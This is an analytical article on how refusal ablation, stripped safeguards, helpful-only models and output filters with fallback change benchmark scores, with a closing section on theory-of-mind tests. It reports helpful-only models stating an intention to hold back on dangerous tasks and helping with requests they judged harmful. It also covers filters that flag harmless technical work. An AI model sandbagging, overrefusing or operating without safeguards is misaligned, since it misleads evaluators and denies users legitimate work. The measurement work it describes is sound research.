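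Fafuła compared two models, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, with refusal-ablated copies made by a single publisher. Each version played the research director of an investment fund. It read the same analysts' notes and debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then predicted whether the share price would go up or down. It also stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and wrote one sentence arguing against its own decision. With 60 companies, 18 weeks and five attempts at each prediction, the four versions made 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused, so any difference between the versions could not come from answers the originals had withheld.

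| Change after refusal ablation | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "up" predictions | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

Both refusal-ablated models were more optimistic than the originals on identical evidence. Fafuła had registered that prediction before collecting the data. The effect on confidence differed between the models. Gemma's average confidence barely changed, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Qwen became more confident.

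Optimism can pass for skill when prices are rising. Over the 18 weeks, the index of Warsaw's 20 largest companies rose in 12 and fell in six. Suppose a forecaster with no skill predicts the index by guessing "up" a share *u* of the time, and the index rises in a share *p* of weeks:

accuracy = *up* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*)

If the forecaster says "up" more often by an amount Δ, accuracy changes by Δ(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the share of weeks that rise. For Gemma, *p* is two-thirds and Δ is 12.2 points, so accuracy rises by about 4 points. In a period with 12 falling weeks and six rising ones, the same change would lower accuracy by about 4 points, although the forecaster knows no more in one case than in the other.

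Gemma's trading results followed this pattern. On the 20 largest companies, the refusal-ablated version gained an average of 0.57% in rising weeks, while the original lost 0.04%. In falling weeks, the ablated version lost 0.61% and the original gained 0.05%. No version beat buying the shares and holding them. These results could be misread in the same way as GPT-4's results on prime numbers in 2023, when people mistook a change in the model's usual answer for a change in its arithmetic. The lower scores on TruthfulQA could have a similar cause, since a model that agrees more readily will do worse on questions built around false beliefs.

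Fafuła argues that the original models had no hidden optimism for the edit to release, because they never refused the task, but this goes a little too far. Safety training might make a model's judgements more cautious without making it refuse, and suppressing the refusal signal might remove some of that caution. The study also did not test removing a random signal as a control, so any edit of similar size might have had the same effect. It covers one task, in Polish, with altered models from one publisher whose method is not fully public.

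Fafuła's experiments show how technical differences can distort comparisons between downloaded "uncensored" models and their originals. The altered Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting prompts, which garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded that whole run and repeated it. An earlier pilot compared two versions whose weights had been compressed with different software, and its main finding did not hold up in the cleaner experiment.

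### Answers released without any gain in reasoning

The largest improvements after safety training is undone are on dangerous questions. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI measured these improvements in five Llama 3 models, from one billion to 405 billion parameters. They measured the models' knowledge separately from their refusals to answer.

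The researchers tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. The questions themselves are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers also took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so they got an answer even when the model was about to refuse. Accuracy rose from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards made no significant difference.

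The test of willingness to comply used 283 openly dangerous questions about biological weapons. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of these, although the 70-billion-parameter model complied much more often than the others. With the safeguards removed, compliance rose to as much as 95%.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two figures to estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities", and call the difference between the original and the stripped model the safety gap:

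effective capability = accuracy × compliance rate

If the score is accuracy multiplied by compliance, a model with 80% accuracy and 5% compliance scores 0.04. Raising compliance to 95% increases the score 19-fold, to 0.76, even though accuracy is unchanged. Refusals lower an ordinary benchmark score in the same way when they are marked wrong. The safety gap was wider in larger models because they contain more knowledge, and the safeguards had kept most of them from including it in their answers.

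The researchers acknowledge that this estimate, the product of accuracy and compliance, may overstate what a model can do. The two figures come from different sets of questions, and a model that handles the harmless set well may give poor answers to the dangerous one. Still, the separate accuracy figures are good evidence that Meta's safety training left the models' knowledge of the subject in place. They provide much less evidence about reasoning, because answering multiple-choice questions requires little of it.

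The researchers also compared two ways of removing safeguards. On 100 harmless trivia questions, another model rated the answers of refusal-ablated models about as highly as those of the original models. Models that had lost their safeguards through further training usually scored 10 to 30 points lower, even though their multiple-choice accuracy had hardly changed. Quality fell even when the further training used only harmless examples, so the retraining itself probably caused the drop. Comparing only these retrained models with the originals could have wrongly suggested that safety training improves answers.

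### Why an unchanged score does not mean safety training was free

Safety training could lower a reasoning score in two ways. The refusal signal might interfere with the model's work on harmless problems, at a cost of *R* points. The training might also have overwritten weights that reasoning depends on, at a cost of *L* points. Suppressing the signal can recover *R* but not *L*, and the edit does some damage of its own, *D*:

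cost of safety training = *R* + *L*

change after suppressing refusal = *R* − *D*

Suppose safety training lowered a model's score by six points, two through interference and four through overwritten weights. If the edit removes the interference but does two points of damage, it will leave the score unchanged. A researcher who concluded that safety training had not lowered the score would be wrong by six points. The loss from overwritten weights, *L*, has no effect on the second line, however large it is.

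If the refusal signal lowered these models' scores on harmless tests by ten points, the edit would have to do almost exactly ten points of damage to each model to offset the gain from removing it. That is very unlikely across 13 models from several families, so *R* must be small on the tests that Arditi and colleagues used. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models, because the edit evidently damages them more and could hide a larger benefit.

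The random-signal control gives a rough estimate of *D*, and that estimate was close to zero on MMLU. It probably understates the damage, since a model is likely to use its refusal signal more than a random one. To measure *L*, researchers need a score from before the safety training, which they have for academic models such as s1.1-32B but rarely for commercial ones.

### What helpful-only models add

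Helpful-only models could be a better comparison than refusal-ablated ones, but the term doesn't always mean that a model skipped safety training. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary of the Llama work, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) use it for models whose safeguards they had removed themselves. A developer's own helpful-only models may also have had safety training. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic describes its helpful-only versions as having their harmlessness safeguards "trained away". That suggests the company first added the safeguards and then removed them, in which case *L* may be missing from this comparison too.

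Helpful-only versions are most useful for testing tasks that the ordinary model would refuse. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, so its result didn't show whether it could. The helpful-only version tried and fell well short, so the model also lacked the ability. Anthropic used a helpful-only version in the same kind of test for Mythos 5.1.

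For Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version in its automated tests on known biological weapons and in trials with human experts. It used the final model for tests that were unlikely to provoke refusals. Anthropic says that it did not directly compare the two versions' performance but expects their abilities in these risk areas to be "broadly similar". This expectation is not a measurement, and it concerns dangerous tasks rather than mathematics or general reasoning, though it is reasonable and Anthropic has much better information than outsiders do. Because the helpful-only version came from an earlier point in training, a difference in scores could also reflect other things the final model learned afterwards.

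The helpful-only version also kept some traces of its safety training. Anthropic had another model check 2,440 records of dangerous-capability tests, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version, for signs of refusing or holding back. It flagged nine, which researchers then reviewed. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but went ahead, and in two it expressed an intention not to try too hard at the most dangerous part of a task. Anthropic doubts that this affected its conclusions much. In a separate set of simulated conversations, the model would recognise that helping with a request was inappropriate and then help anyway. Evidently it could still judge what was harmful, though it mostly no longer acted on that judgement.

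Anthropic and other developers with helpful-only models already have most of what they need to compare reasoning scores fairly. The FAR.AI team has urged companies to publish safety results from before and after safeguards are added, and including a mathematics test in each set would take little extra work.

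## What happens when filters outside the model withhold answers?

Filters outside the model don't change its ability, but they can reduce its score on a reasoning test by anything from nothing to the full amount. The reduction depends on the share of questions they catch and on what the user receives in place of the model's answer. Outsiders can measure it because, since June 2026, Anthropic has released two versions with identical weights, Claude Fable for the public and Claude Mythos for vetted customers.

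Hacking is the clearest example of a withheld ability. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive cybersecurity in a mode that blocks flagged responses outright, and Fable made no progress. Anthropic says Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, is the strongest model in the world at this work. Someone who saw only Fable's results would wrongly conclude that the model can't hack.

### How a filter handles a request

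Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. The company made the classifiers cautious so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and it warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It had previously blocked only a narrow group of biology and chemistry questions about weapons, but with Fable 5 it extended the filter to most requests in those subjects.

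Anthropic's announcement and The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, explain what happens to a request:

1. The classifiers screen the request before Fable answers it.
2. If none of them flags it, Fable answers. Anthropic says that in sessions without a flag, Fable 5's performance is "effectively the same" as that of Mythos 5.
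3. If a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers in Fable's place.
4. If a classifier flags a request that came through the API, the interface for other people's software, the customer gets a refusal and no answer. Customers can choose to turn on a fallback, which retries the request on Opus 4.8.

A model that works as an agent runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, so a single task can give the classifiers many chances to step in. If each step has a probability *q* of triggering a flag, and the steps are independent, then over *n* steps:

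chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

When *q* is 1%, a single question has a 1% chance of triggering a flag, and a task of 50 independent steps has about a 39% chance of triggering at least one. Real steps are not independent, but a long task is still more likely to trigger a flag than a short one.

LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* (2026), from a company that makes software for biologists, reports that on most of its benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after Fable 5.1 had begun its analysis. In the median such case, the model had already run four commands and produced about 1,900 tokens of output. Many of these refusals followed the opening of a data file, which suggests that the file's contents, not the question, set off the filter. The refusal rate also varied with the harness, the program that runs a model as an agent. On one test, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3%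 of the time in one harness and 16.8% in another.

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against using it to develop frontier AI models, and this one acted without telling the user. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, Anthropic explained that it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and so catch fewer harmless requests. Within 48 hours of the launch, it called the choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic revised section 1.5 of the system card to describe a safeguard that falls back to an Opus model, as Fable 5's other safeguards do.

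The invisible version reportedly affected 0.03% of queries, far too few to move a benchmark average. Mowshowitz thinks it did more harm than a visible safeguard that triggered ten times as often, because anyone who got an odd answer about machine learning could suspect sabotage. Testers have a similar reason to prefer visible safeguards, since they can count refusals and fallbacks and work out how much each lowered the score. They can't distinguish the effect of an invisible safeguard from a lack of ability.

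Even a visible fallback is easy to miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event rather than in the answer. According to The Batch, evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work.

### Calculating the cost of a filter

Let *f* be the share of questions that the filter flags and *a* the model's accuracy on the questions it answers itself. On the flagged questions, let *b* be the fallback model's accuracy and *u* the accuracy the original model would have without the filter. A tester can report any of four scores.

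| Treatment of flagged questions | Score | Who receives this performance |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback model answers | (1 − *f*)*a* + *fb* | Users of Anthropic's apps, and API customers who turn fallback on |
| They count as failures | (1 − *f*)*a* | API customers without fallback |
| The tester leaves them out | *a* | Only people whose requests never trigger the filter |
| The original model answers, unfiltered | (1 − *f*)*a* + *fu* | Vetted users, in the fields where Anthropic lifts the filter |

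The score with fallback is a composite of two models' work. Subtracting it from the unfiltered score gives the cost of the filter:

cost with fallback = *f*(*u* − *b*)

cost with refusals as failures = *fu*

With fallback, a filter can therefore flag many questions and lower the score only slightly, provided that the weaker model is nearly as good at answering them. ProgramBench, a programming test, is an extreme case because Fable 5's classifiers flagged all of it. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: Capabilities* reports that Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% on the test, and Opus 4.8 between 79% and 88%. A Fable user with fallback would get Opus 4.8's performance and lose about five points, while a user without fallback would get no answers.

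The formula assumes that one model answers each question. On an agent's task, Fable may do the first half and Opus the rest, in which case *b* measures how well Opus finishes a job that Fable started.

### Anthropic's own comparison

The company has published scores for both versions since the first release. Fable 5 scored very slightly lower than Mythos 5 on almost every coding test, according to a blog post by the company Digital Applied (2026) summarising the system card. Digital Applied attributes the difference to fallback and reports that on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done by typing commands, 20.9% of Fable's trials triggered a refusal and passed to Opus 4.8 partway through. If the filter flags a fifth of the trials and the total score falls by only one point, then Opus 4.8 scored about five points lower on those trials than Mythos would have.

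For version 5.1, Anthropic put both products in one table. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, quotes these scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42.0% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |

A footnote quoted by paddo attributes the gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The 66 tasks cover computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and the performance of graphics chips. None of these is cybersecurity, so the classifier seems to have misclassified ordinary technical work as hacking.

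The gap is 5.1 points. paddo gives a standard error of about two points for each model and concludes that the gap is real, which is a little too confident. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points

and the gap is 1.8 times that. Two versions with the same true score would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time. The better reason to believe Anthropic's explanation is that the weights are identical and the company can see which tasks its safeguards interrupted. Comparing the two versions on only the uninterrupted tasks would settle it, since their scores there should match to within chance.

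A gap of 5.1 points isn't enough to work out how often the filter intervened. The filter could have flagged 10% of the tasks and lowered the average score on those tasks by 51 points, or flagged 30% and lowered it by 17. The figure also may not apply to the filter that customers have now. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than before and that its biology safeguards trigger 85% less often on harmless questions.

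Anthropic used a harsher rule on two other tests, AutomationBench and OSWorld, which involves operating desktop software. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 "scored a zero" on tasks where the safeguards intervened, according to the system card, as quoted by paddo. The models therefore got no credit for work that a user with fallback would have received. Comparing Fable's deficit on OSWorld with its deficit on a test that allowed fallback mixes differences in scoring with differences between the tests.

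### What outside evaluators measured

Outside evaluators could not access Mythos 5 when it launched, so they had no unfiltered score to compare with Fable's. They differed on whether to let Opus 4.8 answer the flagged questions.

#### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, tested Fable 5 before its release with fallback on. Fable scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and ranked first. About 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, fell back to Opus 4.8.

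On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53% and fell back on 9% of the questions. Those questions contributed between zero and nine percentage points to its score, and without the filter the model would also have earned between zero and nine points on them. Its unfiltered score must therefore lie between 44% and 62%.

The filter's effect on Fable 5's score can be roughly estimated from its lead over Opus 4.8, which was more than seven points. Since Opus answered the flagged questions in both cases, the whole lead must come from the other 91%, where it averages nearly eight points. If Mythos would have led Opus by the same margin on the flagged questions, the filter lowered Fable's score by 0.09 × 8, or about 0.7 points.

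The filter mattered even less on GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional work, where Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on 2% of tasks. For Fable 5.1, which could fall back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, Artificial Analysis reported fallback as a share of the text produced, about 4% across the Index. This figure can't be compared directly with Fable 5's 8% of tasks, because flagged tasks may involve much more or less text than average.

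#### Vals AI and GPQA

The marking rule made the biggest difference in results from Vals AI, another testing company. It found that Fable 5 often refused questions through the API, especially those related to biology and cybersecurity, so it ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists GPQA among the four tests mainly affected. The Batch reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback, ranking second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

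Nobody should read the lower figure as a measure of the model's scientific reasoning. It combines what the model got wrong with what the filter never let it answer, and the share of flagged questions can be worked out from the two scores. Suppose Fable's accuracy on the questions it answered was about 93%:

(1 − *f*) × 0.93 = 0.5556, so *f* ≈ 0.40

The filter then flagged about 40% of the test. The unfiltered model would have scored 55.56% if it got every flagged question wrong and about 96% if it got every one right:

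0.5556 + 0.40 × 0 ≈ 56%

0.5556 + 0.40 × 1 ≈ 96%

The assumed 93% accuracy for Fable makes little difference to the flagged share, which must lie between 38% and 44% if both scores come from the same answers. Fallback added 37.62 points to the score, so the filter must have flagged at least 37.62% of the questions, even if Opus 4.8 answered all of them correctly. Fable got 55.56% of the whole test right by itself, so the filter can't have flagged more than the remaining 44.44%. The top of the range for the unfiltered score is less certain and could be anywhere from 93% to 100%, depending on how many of the unflagged questions Fable got wrong.

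The bottom of the range is arithmetically possible but not credible, because a stronger model than Opus 4.8 is very unlikely to have failed all the flagged questions. For the composite to reach 93.18%, Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 85% of them correctly, and about 93% on the assumption above. Mowshowitz also reports a GPQA Diamond score of 94% from Anthropic's system card and says the company considers the test saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

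The filter blocked about two-fifths of the test. With fallback on, it lowered the score by less than three points, assuming the unfiltered model could have scored at most 96%. Without fallback, it lowered the score by nearly 40 points.

Fable 5 refused two-fifths of a graduate science test, but counting refusals as failures lowered its overall score on the Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, according to The Batch. A customer who looked only at the overall score would not notice the refusals.

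Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallback to Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Its score was 79.03% when the 23 fallback-assisted tasks, out of 267, were counted as failures. These scores correspond to 227 and 211 successes, so 16 of the 23 assisted tasks succeeded.

| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | Tasks | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
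| Fable alone | 244 | 211 | 86.5% |
| With help from a fallback model | 23 | 16 | 69.6% |
| Composite | 267 | 227 | 85.0% |

At best, an unfiltered model would have completed the seven assisted tasks that failed and scored 87.6%, so the filter lowered the score here by at most 2.6 points. The difference between 86.5% and 69.6% may come from the weaker models, from the interruption, or from the flagged tasks already being harder.

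#### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long professional tasks that experts had already completed in their own jobs. An agent that refuses and produces no file scores zero. Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the public tasks and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%, both running in Claude Code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex agent, passed 24.0%.

The Batch adds a breakdown of Fable's result. On tasks that Fable completed by itself, it passed 22.8%. On tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, the rate was 17.6%. The article also says that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks, and these figures don't fit together:

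0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% ≈ 21.0%

A composite of 22.0% would require a flagged share of about 15%. The Batch doesn't explain the mismatch, but the figures probably come from different sets of runs. The breakdown fits whole numbers exactly if, of the 152 public tasks, Fable did 101 alone and passed 23, and 9 of the other 51 succeeded with Opus's involvement. GPT-5.5's score of 23.8%, which The Batch sets beside Fable's 22.8%, would then be 24 out of the same 101. On this reading, the safeguards intervened on 34% of the tasks, close to the reported 35%, and the composite is 32 out of 152, or 21.1%.

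The published 22.0% corresponds to 33.5 passes, and Fable's 20.9% on the paper's middle tier of 55 tasks corresponds to 11.5. Half a pass makes sense only if some tasks were run more than once. The whole discrepancy is one and a half tasks, which repeated runs could easily produce.

By the same reconstruction, three more passes among the 51 flagged tasks would have erased the difference between 22.8% and 17.6%. The test is too small to show whether fallback hurt Fable's performance, although some loss is likely because Opus 4.8 scored lower overall.

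#### A test that did not happen

ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention rule. ARC Prize keeps part of its test set private and requires providers to retain none of the data. Anthropic retains all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attempts to get around the filters. The rule therefore prevented a measurement of Fable 5's reasoning on puzzles that the filters probably would not have flagged.

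### Why the answered questions are not a fair sample

Scoring only the questions that a filter lets through doesn't give the model's true score, because the filter blocks questions by subject rather than at random. The Batch reports that Vals AI found Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. GPQA covers biology, chemistry and physics, so physics is heavily overrepresented among the questions Fable 5 answered.

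Suppose a test has 60 physics questions and 40 biology questions, and a model can answer 90% of the physics and 60% of the biology. Without a filter, it would score 78%. If a filter blocks all the biology, the model's score on the remaining questions is 90%, which is 12 points too high. If biology were its stronger subject, the same filter would make the score too low. Nobody can tell the direction of the error from the answered questions alone.

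The share that a filter removes also varies greatly from one test to another.

| Test of Fable 5 | Share flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Intelligence Index (ten tests) | About 8% | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench | 20.9% | Digital Applied |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | The Batch |
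| GPQA Diamond | 38% to 44% | Calculated from the two Vals AI scores |
| ProgramBench | 100% | The Batch |

Anthropic says the filter is triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions in ordinary use. Most of these tests trigger it more often because they contain many of the scientific and technical questions it was built to catch. A benchmark average can therefore overstate the filter's effect on a typical user and understate its effect on a biologist.

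The classifiers also have more opportunities to interrupt a long agent task than a short one, so uninterrupted tasks will tend to be shorter. If those are also easier, a score based only on them will overstate the model's ability.

Scoring every model on the same unflagged questions makes the comparison between models fairer. Agents' Last Exam did this when it compared Fable's results on unflagged tasks with other models' results on the same tasks. This shows which model is better at the remaining questions, but not how Fable would have done on the ones the filter removed.

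The same kind of selection complicates a safety result for Fable 5.1. paddo describes tests by the security company Gray Swan, in which an attacker tries to make a coding agent do something harmful. In one test, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests, and no attack succeeded in the 369 that Fable answered itself. A stronger attacker sometimes succeeded against the fallback model, but never in Fable's 2,826 direct answers. paddo concludes that the fallback is the weak point.

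That may be right, but the classifiers had passed the most suspicious requests to Opus, the fallback model, so Opus faced harder attacks than Fable did. A fair test would give Mythos the same requests that Opus received. Anthropic's alignment tests come closer, because they compare the combination of Fable 5.1 and its fallbacks with Mythos 5.1 alone. The combination measured "slightly less aligned" because the filters sent some requests that Mythos would have refused to fallback models that answered them.

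### Which score counts?

The Batch argues that the composite is the relevant score for someone deciding whether to pay for Fable, because it reflects the service the customer will receive. A score without the classifiers, it adds, describes a version the public can't use. paddo similarly calls the published number "the score of the model you are allowed". On this view, it would be misleading to advertise Mythos's 60.9% to people who will get Fable, which scored 55.8%.

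But no single composite fits every customer. A lawyer whose work never touches the filtered subjects gets the full model. A biologist using an Anthropic app gets Opus 4.8 for most questions, and one using the API without fallback gets refusals. These biologists could be missing a lot. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although the company had not trained them for the task. Anthropic cited the result both as a sign that the model could help medicine and as a reason for filtering biology so broadly.

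The unfiltered score measures what the weights alone can do. Safety researchers need it because someone may get around the filter or steal the weights, and Anthropic's vetted customers need it because they use the model with some filters off. It is also the right score for deciding whether restrictions damage reasoning, because any drop in Fable's score caused by fallback comes from Opus's poorer reasoning.

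The Batch says that Anthropic's safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That is true of GPQA for anyone without access to Mythos, but the problem is much smaller on tests where the filter flags few tasks. When 2% of tasks are flagged and each is marked right or wrong, the composite score can't differ from the unfiltered score by more than two percentage points. Readers can calculate the bounds on the unfiltered score if evaluators publish the share of tasks flagged, the score with fallback, and the score with refusals counted as failures.

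Those numbers go out of date when the developer adjusts the filter. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after its launch, then restored it with an additional cybersecurity classifier and, according to paddo, unchanged weights. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, ran its APEX-SWE programming benchmark before the suspension and again after access returned. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported a score of 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points. After the return, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* (2026) reported 54.8%.

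| Mercor's tests of Fable 5 | June release | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration tasks | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, observability tasks | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all of the loss was in observability, which means finding faults from the records that running software produces. Scores on integration tasks fell by two points, and those on APEX-Agents, which covers law, banking and consulting, barely changed. A new filter is a more likely cause than a loss of skill, although Mercor's remark that the model seems to struggle with diagnosis as opposed to construction makes it sound like the latter. Diagnosing faults in a live system can look a lot like probing it for weaknesses, and a general decline in reasoning would probably have lowered the other scores too.

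## How do models' theory-of-mind scores compare with people's?

In 2023, the best models scored as well as adults on most standard written tests. In the broadest comparison, GPT-4 matched or beat adults on four tests and fell behind on a fifth, apparently because it withheld an answer it could have given. People still do better on several newer tests designed to be hard for models, although at least one of those studies tested only a few people. GPT-5 has beaten people at a game in which players must work out how far ahead an opponent is thinking.

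### How the tests work

Psychologists created most of these tests to study children, or people with conditions such as autism and schizophrenia. A typical test item is a short story with questions about what the characters know, believe or feel. Here are examples of four kinds.

| Test | Story | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Priya leaves her umbrella in the cupboard and goes out. While she is away, her brother moves it to the car. | Where will Priya look for the umbrella? | In the cupboard |
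| Higher-order belief | The same, except that Priya sees him through the window and he doesn't notice her. | Where does her brother think she will look? | In the cupboard |
| Faux pas | Tom brings a cake he has baked to an office party. Ines takes a bite and tells him that whoever made it should stick to buying cakes. | Did Ines know that Tom had made it? | No |
| From belief to action | The brake cable of Mara's bicycle has snapped inside its casing, where nobody can see it. Mara is late for work. | Will she ride the bicycle or take it to be repaired? | Ride it |

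In the false-belief story, the reader knows the umbrella is in the car but has to set that knowledge aside. A careful tester adds a control story in which the brother phones Priya to tell her about the move. Anyone who assumes characters are always mistaken will get the control wrong.

In the second story, the brother believes that Priya believes the umbrella is in the cupboard. Because this is a belief about another belief, the question is second-order, while the first story's is first-order. Some researchers also count the reader's own thought, which raises each order by one.

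In the cake story, the reader has to infer that Ines was unaware and that Tom was hurt, knowing that people rarely insult a colleague's baking to his face. The bicycle question doesn't mention belief, so the reader must notice that Mara can't know about the cable and use that to predict what she will do.

Other common tests cover irony, hints and "strange stories", in which a character says something untrue for a reason such as sparing someone's feelings.

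### Children aged seven to ten

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models with 73 children from two schools in the Netherlands. The 37 children aged seven or eight read first- and second-order false-belief stories and seven strange stories. A right answer earned one point, and two raters awarded up to two more for the explanation. The 36 children aged nine or ten took the Imposing Memory test, which has two long stories and 22 true-or-false questions. Ten questions are about nested mental states, and the other 12 are about facts in the story, to check whether a wrong answer is only a lapse of memory.

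Because models may have seen the published stories during training, the researchers also gave them rewritten false-belief and strange stories. Some changed only the names and objects, while others had an entirely new plot.

GPT-4 had the highest average score and beat the children. Its score on the strange stories was close to perfect, and rewriting them made almost no difference to the larger models' scores. Second-order false beliefs were harder. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did better than the children on average across all the versions, but substantially worse on the stories with new plots. GPT-4 was the only model to do well at every level of the Imposing Memory test, which nobody had published in that form.

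Most children can pass a simple false-belief test from about the age of four, but these seven- and eight-year-olds averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order stories and 0.225 on the second-order ones. They had to read the stories on a screen, type their answers and explain them, and van Duijn and colleagues think these demands lowered the scores. Models have no trouble reading or typing, so outscoring these children is weaker evidence of theory of mind than it seems.

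No base model reached the children's average, even though the researchers made the task easier for them by turning questions into sentences to complete. This result doesn't support the idea that restrictions weaken theory of mind, but it is little evidence against it, because base models lack instruction tuning as well as restrictions.

### Adults on five tests

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave five tests to 250 adults, about 50 per test. They also ran GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's chat model LLaMA2-70B through every test 15 times, starting a new chat each time, and marked people and models by the same criteria. The table compares each model's scores with people's.

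| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Both near the maximum | Both near the maximum | Both near the maximum |
| Irony | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Hints | Higher | No clear difference | Lower |
| Strange stories | Higher | No clear difference | Lower |
| Faux pas | Lower | Much lower | Higher |

GPT-4's lead over people was clear on the strange stories but only just reached statistical significance on irony and hints. Four of the five tests are publicly available, so the researchers wrote new stories for those four. GPT-4 did about as well on the new stories as on the published ones, which makes it unlikely that it was reciting remembered answers. The researchers warn that this check is weaker for false belief and faux pas, because a model could use the same shortcuts on a new story with the same structure.

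### Why GPT-4 did badly on faux pas

The faux pas test had 15 stories, each followed by four questions. Strachan and colleagues scored only the last question, which was whether the speaker knew the fact that made the remark hurtful. The correct answer was always no. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 recognised that the listener would be hurt. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 answered that the story didn't make this clear. The great majority of the two models' errors were of this kind, and only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know.

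GPT-4's answer is wrong under the marking scheme but literally true, because the story never states what Lisa knew. To pass, a reader has to commit to the most likely explanation without full evidence.

The researchers considered three possible causes of GPT-4's errors. It might have failed to infer what the speaker knew, or found several explanations equally plausible. It might also have identified the most likely explanation but not committed to it, which they call hyperconservatism. To test these possibilities, they asked the models whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every story right. GPT-3.5 also improved, but still missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

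That result alone proves little, because a model that always answered "didn't know" would also get every story right. The researchers therefore wrote six more stories with three endings each. In one, Amanda meets Michael at a school reunion. He was an awkward boy who wrote poetry but is now confident. Amanda either mocks the awkward poet from her English class, which implies that she hasn't recognised him; asks whether Michael still writes poetry, which implies that she has; or asks where the bar is, which implies neither. Nine hundred people each answered one version of one story, and each model answered every version 15 times.

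GPT-4's answers shifted with the endings, as people's did. It differed from people mainly in how often it endorsed neither explanation.

| What the ending implies | GPT-4 unsure | People unsure |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker didn't know | 6 of 90 (7%) | 11 of 303 (4%) |
| Nothing either way | 42 of 90 (47%) | 28 of 303 (9%) |
| The speaker knew | 17 of 90 (19%) | 0 of 298 (0%) |

When the ending implies nothing, being unsure is reasonable, and people were arguably too ready to guess. The last row is better evidence of excessive caution, because GPT-4 was unsure in almost a fifth of cases where no person was unsure.

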